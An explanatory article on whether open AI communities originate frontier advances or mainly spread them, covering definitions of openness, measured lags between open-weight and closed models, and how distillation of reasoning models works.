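# Do open communities advance frontier AI capability or mainly spread it?

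## Who counts as an open community, and what counts as an advance

Open communities in artificial intelligence are volunteers, hobbyists, academic groups and non-profit organisations that publish their AI work. They adapt existing models to new uses, shrink them to run on ordinary computers, reproduce methods that companies keep secret and, more rarely, train their own models from scratch. Most of the activity concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It grew quickly after February 2023, when Meta launched its LLaMA model and a copy leaked to outsiders about a week later.

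Some researchers regard open communities as a source of ideas that even the largest companies need. Others think the discoveries happen inside a few well-funded laboratories, and that outsiders mainly make them cheaper and more widely available. The two groups often misunderstand each other because they disagree about who belongs to the community and which results count as progress.

### How developers make a language model

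A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a list of numbers that is often many billions long and starts out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, much of it from the internet. At each point, software compares the model's prediction with the fragment that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it still only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

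Post-training makes this raw model useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones. The reward can be based on human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

Developers measure the computing work, or compute, in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text. Pretraining a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion operations, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

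Pretraining costs far more than post-training, and this has shaped who does each. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cited an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Later changes to a finished model typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Post-training at the leading laboratories has since become much more elaborate, but someone who could never afford pretraining can still often afford to modify a model that another organisation has pretrained.

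### Open weights and full openness

A finished model is a file of numbers. Its developer can keep the file on private servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic does with Claude, or let anyone download it. A model that anyone can download is called open-weight. People can run it on their own machines and alter it, within the terms of its licence, but they may know little about how it was made.

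A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Ai2 and fully Open AI models*, also lists training recipes and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Researchers can study or modify the finished model with the weights alone, but the data and code let them repeat the training with one thing changed and see what difference it made.

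The term "open source" has no settled meaning in AI. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) reserved it for models released with weights, data and code. He placed Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along the spectrum of openness because Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all. Yet Lambert accepted in an interview with the newsletter Turing Post in early 2026 that in everyday use "open source" just means that the weights are available. Arguments about "open source AI" are therefore often about models that nobody outside the company could reproduce from scratch.

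### Three groups that share the label

Volunteers and hobbyists work on their own or rented hardware, usually building on someone else's model. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduces a leaked Google memo with a timeline of such efforts. Nine days after LLaMA leaked, Artem Andreenko had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, though too slowly to be practical. Six days later, Georgi Gerganov had it running at a usable speed on a MacBook's CPU.

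Academic and non-profit groups have salaries, grants and sometimes a lot of computing power. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers on a chat server, released Pythia in 2023, a family of models of different sizes for studying how behaviour changes with scale. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle makes the fully open Olmo models, which Lambert helped to build. Marin is a fully open project associated with Percy Liang at Stanford. The budgets are large by university standards. Lambert told Turing Post that Ai2 spent millions of dollars on machine-written training data for Olmo 3, much of it through a federal grant of supercomputer time. He said the equivalent spending at frontier laboratories was closer to billions.

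Companies that release weights are a separate group, with commercial reasons for openness. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Meta earlier released the weights of its Llama models. Chinese developers told Lambert that wealthy American customers would not send data to a service in China, so downloadable weights were the only way to reach them.

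Open communities are hard to separate from companies. Hugging Face is a company, yet it publishes fully open models. Non-profits and hobbyists routinely build on company releases, and much of the American open ecosystem has relied on money from Nvidia. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, Lambert (2026) predicted in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that this funding would very likely disappear.

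The answer depends on whether companies that release open-weight models count as part of the community. A timeline in Lambert's Harvard lecture lists 18 key open-weight releases, from LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, all made by companies. Non-profits appear on a separate list of models important for research. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) likewise describes about 1,500 mainline models, from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, as the foundation on which researchers and entrepreneurs build. If the community includes these companies, it has trained models that compete with all but the best closed ones. Otherwise, it loses credit for its strongest general-purpose models, and its remaining contributions are methods, tools, modified models and a smaller set of fully open models.

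The narrower definition of an open community, which excludes companies that release their own models, is more informative because it doesn't credit volunteers with results that came from a company's training budget. Under that definition, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a company's work, and the community's contribution is what outsiders did after its release.

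### Spreading a capability and raising the best one

Suppose the best AI model solves 80 out of 100 competition mathematics problems, and its owner runs it only on private servers. Three invented cases show what an outside group might add.

- **Diffusion.** Volunteers produce a small model that also solves 80 problems and runs on a laptop. Many more people now have the capability, but the best score anywhere is still 80.
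- **The same capability for less compute.** A university group finds a training method that reaches 80 problems with a fifth of the FLOP. The best score has not moved, although the price of reaching it has.
- **A frontier advance.** A non-profit writes a program that makes the best model check and retry its work, and the combination solves 90. No earlier system had done so.

A method can also be a frontier advance if it makes the best systems better, even if its inventors never own one. This makes the university group's result hard to classify when it first appears. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of any efficiency gain. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000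 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone get more from the budget they already have. The university's method therefore helps a small group reach 80 problems and also helps the owner of a giant data centre go past 80.

Their model assumes that everybody can use the improvement, and it predicts that the biggest spenders will still reach new capabilities first, except on tasks with a ceiling, where the leaders have little left to gain and others catch up. This implies that an open community could originate every important idea in the field and still never have the best AI model, so a ranking of AI models cannot show who originated the methods inside them. Counting an efficiency finding as an advance requires evidence that it still works at large scale and that a leading developer adopted it.

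Researchers express the size of such a finding as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. For the university group, with invented totals:

The old method needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to solve 80 problems, and the new method needs 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

The same measure works for improvements to a finished model. Davidson and colleagues take a model trained with compute C, apply the improvement and record the new score. They estimate C′, the compute that an unimproved model would have needed for that score, and the gain is C′/C. They warn against reading too much into the result, because a model that learns to use a calculator may show a large gain in arithmetic and none elsewhere, whereas five times more training compute tends to improve performance on all kinds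 of tasks.

The gain can also depend on the size of the experiment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain as a function of compute. They compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network, and find that its advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. A group with little hardware could undervalue an idea whose advantage grows with scale, or never notice it.

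Leading laboratories have models and methods that they do not publish, so an outsider can show that a result is new to the public frontier (the best released systems) but can seldom show that no company already had it.

### The case that communities originate

The boldest statement of this view came from a leaked Google memo. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, and reported that it had circulated internally in early April 2023. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, and that open source would eventually overtake both. Patel and Ahmad, who verified the memo before publishing it, said that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

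Sernau based his argument on how quickly people could run cheap experiments. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, so the update can be thousands of times smaller than the full model. Training an update cost about $100 and took less than a day. Updates can also build on each other. One person can improve how a model follows instructions, and another can then add dialogue or tool use. Sernau expected the accumulated improvements to overcome the head start of larger models, which their owners must periodically retrain at great cost. He also thought secrecy was futile because researchers move between companies and take their knowledge with them.

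Most of the memo's examples are diffusion by the test above. Getting a model onto a phone or a laptop spreads a capability that already existed. Vicuna, a chatbot that a group of universities trained for $300, started from Meta's weights and learned from users' conversations with ChatGPT. Sernau himself granted that Google's models were still slightly better. One example, LLaMA-Adapter, counts as a narrow advance because it set a new record on ScienceQA, a test of science questions with pictures, after an hour of training. LoRA came from researchers at Microsoft in 2021.

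Jim Zemlin revived the argument in *We Have No Moat* (2025), after DeepSeek-R1. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, so he has a stake in the outcome. His main example was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face released an open version a day later, which by his own account was close but not yet comparable. This is good evidence of fast replication but little evidence about invention.

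Davidson and colleagues give the view stronger economic support. Most of the improvements they surveyed raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, at a tiny fraction of the price, so they concluded that a wide range of people could extend what frontier models can do. This doesn't show that outsiders actually do so, and several of the examples, including WebGPT and AlphaCode, came from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind.

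Lambert makes a longer-term case for open research. He told Turing Post that academic work drives exploration "in a way that companies can't really nurture", and that this exploration takes place in open models. His example is the hybrid model, which combines the transformer's usual mechanism for relating words to one another with one that needs less computation. An early version called Mamba caused great excitement and then disappointed. After about two and a half years of tinkering, Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia had built hybrid models, and Ai2 was working on one.

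In his October 2024 essay *Why I build open language models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert called most of his work at Ai2 "not something I would consider particularly novel". He thought open efforts on RLHF were possibly years behind, and he planned to do what the closed laboratories were doing and share it. He claimed one exception, the dataset behind Ai2's image-reading model Molmo, which he said was something the frontier laboratories had not worked out.

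### The case that communities mainly spread

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the opposite answer in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "basically all of frontier algorithmic progress happens at labs these days" and that academia was "surprisingly irrelevant". He argued that open models were good in 2024 because the labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, including the basic recipe of training transformers on internet text. Since the labs had stopped doing so, he expected their unpublished methods to become equivalent to having ten or a hundred times more compute, and open models to fall far behind.

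Aschenbrenner makes the claim in a chapter about espionage to show that the secrets are worth guarding, and he offers no data for it there. He and Sernau agree that secrets leak easily through gossip and recruitment, but they disagree about where the ideas originate.

*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a 2025 LessWrong post criticising forecasts that leave out open models, replied that the prediction was not holding up because open models were only about a year behind. This objection addresses the forecast but not the claim about origins. Open models might stay close because outsiders invent a great deal, or because well-funded companies release weights and learn from the closed models' outputs, and the size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

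Lambert's version of the diffusion view holds even if the gap between open and closed models stays constant. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, February 2026) argued that the best open models were holding steady at roughly six months behind and would most likely stay six to nine months behind. Other researchers have measured this lag in several ways. In his account, closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and open models later make those tasks cheap. He credited much of the catching up to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thought open models would win outright only if something fundamental changed, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training or a practical way to combine and share expert models.

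Lambert argues both that open models will always be behind and that they spur research, and he recommends one of his essays on each point in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026). He also campaigns for American investment in open models through the ATOM Project, which he announced in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* (2025), so his admission that they trail runs against his own interest.

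The two positions are compatible because one concerns finished models and the other concerns methods. A community whose models are always six months behind can still contribute methods, provided its findings reach the leading developers. Whether they do is hard to observe. Lambert recalls that when Llama was the standard open model, researchers in the United States and China all experimented on it and their results influenced later models, though Meta never told them directly how.

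## How far open models trail the frontier

Lambert estimates that open models run six to nine months behind, and other estimates range from about two months to ten. Almost all of these estimates compare companies' open-weight models with other companies' closed models. They still bear on who originates progress, because an open model that had clearly led the field would be good evidence that new capabilities can begin outside the closed laboratories.

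### Calculating a lag

An open model's lag is usually calculated as the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to reach its score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method to major releases since May 2024.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December.

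- **At release:** 1 September to 4 November is 64 days.
- **On 3 December:** 1 September to 3 December is 93 days.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a score Claude Fable 5 had reached in early June. Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag between open models and the frontier grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it looks smallest just after a release. This helps explain why, as Lambert observed, people announce every four to six months that open models are closer than ever. Dborin used a plot of such lags to predict, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, that open models would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for the same date.

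Under this rule, a small difference in score can also change the measured lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January and a new one scores 120 in June. An open model that scores 100 in July counts as six months behind, but one that scores 101 counts as only one month behind, even though it scores 19 points below the June model.

### Averages of three to four months

A single test works poorly for tracking models over a long period, because it stops separating them once most do well on it. Analysts therefore combine many tests. Raschka's scale is the Progress Index from *AI Trends*, a set of charts by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index relies on item response theory, a technique from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar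 framework, which can compare two models even if they were never given the same tests.

The research group Epoch AI compares models on its own combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if the remaining difference could be statistical noise. By that standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B caught up with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the summer of 2024 and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

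Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 with a somewhat different method. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months by this test and six months when Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher.

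The average gap in that period was 8 ECI points. The points have no meaning by themselves, but Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, a 5-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon. The evaluation group METR defines time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. At that rate, an 8-point gap corresponds to tasks about three times as long.

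Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons directly and put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones in September. In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models do. The horizon of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. Mozilla's calculation gives that projection only limited support, since Mozilla itself calls the calculation simplified and has long campaigned for open software.

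### How close did DeepSeek-R1 come?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview. Estimates of how far R1 trailed the frontier range from about one month to more than eight.

Raschka put R1's lag at 130 days, counting from the release of o1-preview. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.9, between o1-preview (136.0) and the full o1 (142.8). By that measure, the first closed model to reach R1's score was o1, which OpenAI made available to developers on 17 December 2024. Counting from that date would give a lag of 34 days.

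Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divided the history of language models into three eras and chose separate benchmarks for each. They work at SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, and ran most of the tests themselves. On their scale, where the best result of an era counts as 100, DeepSeek's R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. No open model closed that gap until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, a lag they counted as 8.5 months.

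The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tests and partly from the question asked. Raschka's method gives the age of the closed model that an open model has matched. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long a particular closed model stayed unmatched, so they kept counting after R1 came out. By their measure, catching up took about half as long in each new era as in the one before. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, by which time the closed laboratories had released better models.

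### Training for the test

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without improving the model much in general, by building practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark and rewarding the model for solving them. Closed laboratories can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do it more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. If so, most published estimates understate how far open models lag.

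In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly 8–10 months behind closed models on the eight private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on the nine public ones. The lag was measured by setting score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counting the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold.

The lag measured on private benchmarks could be too high. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score unnoticed. OpenAI also had access to some of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and that access may have helped closed models cross its thresholds early. Even so, a lag of more than six months on unfamiliar material fits other results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its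 studies, includes a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

The gap also depends on the type of task. Lambert (2026) argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single "distance" hides which capabilities each model has. Mozilla reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered at the top of a leaderboard where developers vote on website code. On professional knowledge work, however, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Most of these comparisons came from the companies selling the models.

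Cloutier and colleagues had a similar experience. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic had built around it.

### Where fully open models stand

Companies built all the open models used to measure these lags. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. If the open community is defined to exclude such companies, it has to be judged by models such as Ai2's Olmo, which are much further behind the frontier.

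According to Ai2's *Newsletter* (2025), Olmo 2 32B became the first fully open model to beat both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini in March 2025. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024. On Epoch AI's index, it scores about the same as Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in early 2024. If Olmo 2 32B also beat GPT-4o mini on that index, it was about a year behind the frontier.

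The frontier had moved a long way by the next generation. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, from December 2025, scores 13.9 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to Design for Online's *AllenAI*, a page that reproduces the company's figures. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 and the best closed model, GPT-5.5, at 60. All three scores probably come from the same version of the index. The best open-weight models were therefore 6 points behind the closed leader and about 40 points ahead of Olmo.

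Size explains some of this. Olmo has 32 billion weights, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The choice of tests also puts Olmo at a disadvantage. According to Design for Online, the slightly earlier Olmo 3 32B Think solved 73.7% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition but only 1.5% of a set of hard command-line tasks. Artificial Analysis dropped that competition, which tested Olmo's best subject, from its index in January 2026 and added a test of professional work, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

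Later comparisons are scarce. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0 of the index in October 2026 but lists no score on it for Olmo 3.1. In a snapshot from 2 November, Raschka (2026) found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 110 models in an online gallery of model designs. Raschka also warned that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed.

### Has the gap widened?

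On the general indices, open models have not fallen far behind the frontier, contrary to Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that they would as the laboratories stopped publishing their methods. In Raschka's series, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch's average lag rose from 3.5 months to 4, a difference well within the uncertainty of the first estimate.

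Another series suggests that the lag has shrunk. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) scored models from every period on a single version of the Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The early part of the series is unreliable because the index consists of tests that were hard in 2026, and older models score so low on them that their order is partly due to chance.

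The best support for Aschenbrenner is the 17-benchmark comparison, where the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has since grown on both public and private tests. A reader who trusts private tests most could therefore say he got the direction right. But the best open-weight models still match closed models less than a year old, so it is hard to call them far behind. His argument was also about secret methods, but developers can learn from a closed model's outputs without knowing how its owner trained it.

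The gap in ability could grow even if the lag in months stayed the same. This would happen if frontier progress sped up, since the frontier would then advance further in four months than it used to. Epoch AI's figures show little sign of this up to May 2026. The average gap was 7 points in its first study and 8 in its second.

### What a lag cannot show

These series are good evidence on whether an open-weight model has led overall. None of the releases Raschka lists led overall, and the closest an open-weight model came on Epoch's index was the tie in 2024. Kimi K3 is an exception in that it beat Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, but on Raschka's scale it was 95 days behind at launch.

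The comparison covers only released models. Cloutier and colleagues noted that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They also considered the possibility that Anthropic's Mythos model was ready by mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use Fable 5. That second delay would be nearly as long as Epoch's average lag. But such delays can't simply be added to the lag, because open-weight developers also need time between training a model and publishing it.

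A lag also doesn't show who invented the methods. If a volunteer published a better way to train models and Anthropic and Moonshot both adopted it, both companies' scores would rise and the lag between them might not change. The chart could look the same if Anthropic had developed the method in secret and Moonshot had worked it out three months later. Telling these cases apart requires tracing individual methods from their first appearance to the models that use them.

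## Distillation: training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to give similar answers. This takes so little computing that university groups have used it to build reasoning models that come close to commercial ones in mathematics. American officials and AI companies say that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation.

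Distillation usually spreads a capability rather than advancing it, because the teacher model could already do what the student learns. The exception would be a student that outperformed its teacher, as a few have on particular tests.

### From a list of questions to a trained student

Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) documented a very small distillation project in *s1*. They worked in four steps:

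1. **Choose the questions.** They gathered about 59,000, mostly in mathematics, from 16 sources.
2. **Collect the teacher's outputs.** Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote an answer to each question, along with a reasoning trace, which is the working that leads to the answer.
3. **Filter them.** They dropped badly formatted examples and any question that one of two existing Qwen models could already solve. From the 24,000 or so that remained, they picked 1,000 spread over 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.
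4. **Train the student.** They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights to reproduce the 1,000 traces and answers. This took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

In the last step, the student learns to predict the next fragment of the teacher's text, as it did with internet text during pretraining.

### Matching probabilities or imitating text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, popularised the term "distillation" in 2015 for a more exact kind of copying, in which the student model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prefers to describe today's practice as training on synthetic data.

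The two methods use different losses. A loss is a number that measures the student's error, and training is designed to reduce it. At any point in a text, let p(v) be the probability the teacher gives to fragment v, and q(v) the probability the student gives it.

- **Matching probabilities:** loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every fragment v in the vocabulary.
- **Imitating text:** loss = −log q(w), where w is the fragment that the teacher actually wrote.

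Suppose there are only three possible next words. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the first loss is −(0.7 log 0.5 + 0.2 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2), or 0.89. Its minimum is 0.80, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher wrote the first word, the second loss would be −log 0.5, or 0.69. Training would then make that word more likely without showing the student how the teacher ranked the other two. Over many samples the second loss averages out to the first, so imitating text teaches the same thing with more noise.

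Matching a teacher's probabilities requires access to its internals. A developer can compute all the probabilities for its own model or an open-weight one, but companies that sell access to closed models return text and at most the probabilities of a few likely text fragments. Outsiders who distil a closed model therefore have to imitate its text.

### Why the first imitations disappointed

In early 2023 several groups trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. One of these models was Vicuna, the $300 chatbot praised in the leaked Google memo. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) tested the approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The results looked excellent at first, and human raters judged about 70% of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

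On tests of factual knowledge and programming, however, the imitation models had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that resembled their training examples. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed their factual errors. Using a larger base model improved the results, whereas adding more imitation data barely helped. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from copying closed models.

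Reasoning traces made imitation much more useful. Besides the answer to a hard problem, a trace contains the intermediate steps, including failed attempts and the checks that exposed them. A student model can learn this way of working and apply it to new problems. OpenAI showed users only summaries of the reasoning behind o1, its first full reasoning model. But DeepSeek displayed R1's reasoning in full and released the model under the permissive MIT licence, so from January 2025 anyone could collect traces from a strong teacher.

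Base models had also improved a great deal since 2023. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how much this mattered. The researchers trained two generations of Alibaba's Qwen, both with 32 billion weights, on the same 817 worked solutions. The newer model solved 57.1% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the older one solved about 10%. The worked solutions therefore seem to bring out knowledge the student acquired in pretraining, which fits the 2023 finding that the base model sets the limit.

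### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into several smaller models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama models on 800,000 samples, and reported the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A later update to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek produced these samples by having a version of its model generate candidate answers, keeping the best and adding examples that did not involve reasoning.

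The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, with 30 problems in 2024. MATH-500 is an easier set of competition problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four answer options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
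| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but it scored 16 points lower on science and about half as high on programming. A model that small can learn to work through an algebra problem, but it has little room to store facts about chemistry. Every student scored below R1 in all three subjects.

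DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding correct answers in mathematics, programming and science. The resulting model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size, and also scored lower on the other tests. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheaper and more effective for small models, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

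Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the 800,000 samples contain about 4 billion tokens. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so one pass through the distillation data takes roughly 1/4,500 as much compute as pretraining. A university can afford that, but it still needs Alibaba's base model and DeepSeek's teacher model.

### Fewer examples, better teachers

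The s1 model and LIMO reduced the amount of data much further. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B solved 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, and training it on the 1,000 s1 examples raised this to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples from which those were selected gave 53.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. A random 1,000 gave 36.7%, so the selection mattered. The team reached 56.7% by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, which often led it to recheck its work.

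Guha, Marten, Keh and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of data more systematically in *OpenThoughts*, an open project led largely by academics. They ran over 1,000 controlled experiments, changing one part of the data recipe at a time. Their final model, with 7 billion weights, solved 53% of the AIME 2025 problems, 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's own student of the same size. The team trained it on 1.2 million examples and found that scores kept rising as the dataset grew. LIMO's few hundred examples are enough to bring out an ability that the student largely has already, but more examples would probably improve its scores further.

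Alibaba's QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the team's target tests. One possible reason is that a small model can't follow the steps of a much larger one. Li, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, where models with up to 3 billion weights often learned more from short traces or from smaller teachers.

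OpenThoughts is the clearest case in this area of an open community adding something of its own. Its student model trained on reasoning from Alibaba's model, but public experiments showed which questions and teachers work best, and the student beat one made by a well-funded company. It was still small and performed well below the best systems of the time.

### How much compute distillation saves

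Epoch AI examined whether companies could keep up with leading laboratories that had ten times as much compute. Distillation seemed the most helpful of the methods it considered. Epoch AI guessed that training on a stronger model's outputs could cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but probably not close it.

The estimate comes from a few comparisons that measure different things. On GPQA, models distilled from R1 matched models that had used several times more pretraining compute, and on MATH the difference was several orders of magnitude. Because the gain varies so much between the two tests, it is weak evidence about general ability. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Training compute is proportional to the amount of text, so this suggests a reduction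 in compute of up to six times, but distillation was only one part of the Olmo 3 recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI gave four reasons for caution:

- Abilities become harder to transfer as the student shrinks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.
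- Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, particularly on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.
- Frontier laboratories could keep their best models to themselves or sell access only to chosen customers.
- Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well, so a developer still needs its own training environments.

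These savings also exclude the cost of developing the teacher. The student's developer spends less because another company has already paid to develop the ability. If every developer relied on distillation, they would soon run out of new abilities to copy.

### Can a student beat its teacher?

A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would only match it. To do better, it needs information that the teacher's typical output lacks, such as the results of a program that checks answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but at least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90.0% of them. If a developer collected 64 attempts at each problem in a similar set and kept only the correct ones, the student would train on correct solutions to about 90% of the problems. It could beat R1's single-attempt score if it learned to produce such solutions reliably, but it would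 have no correct solutions to learn from for the other 10%.

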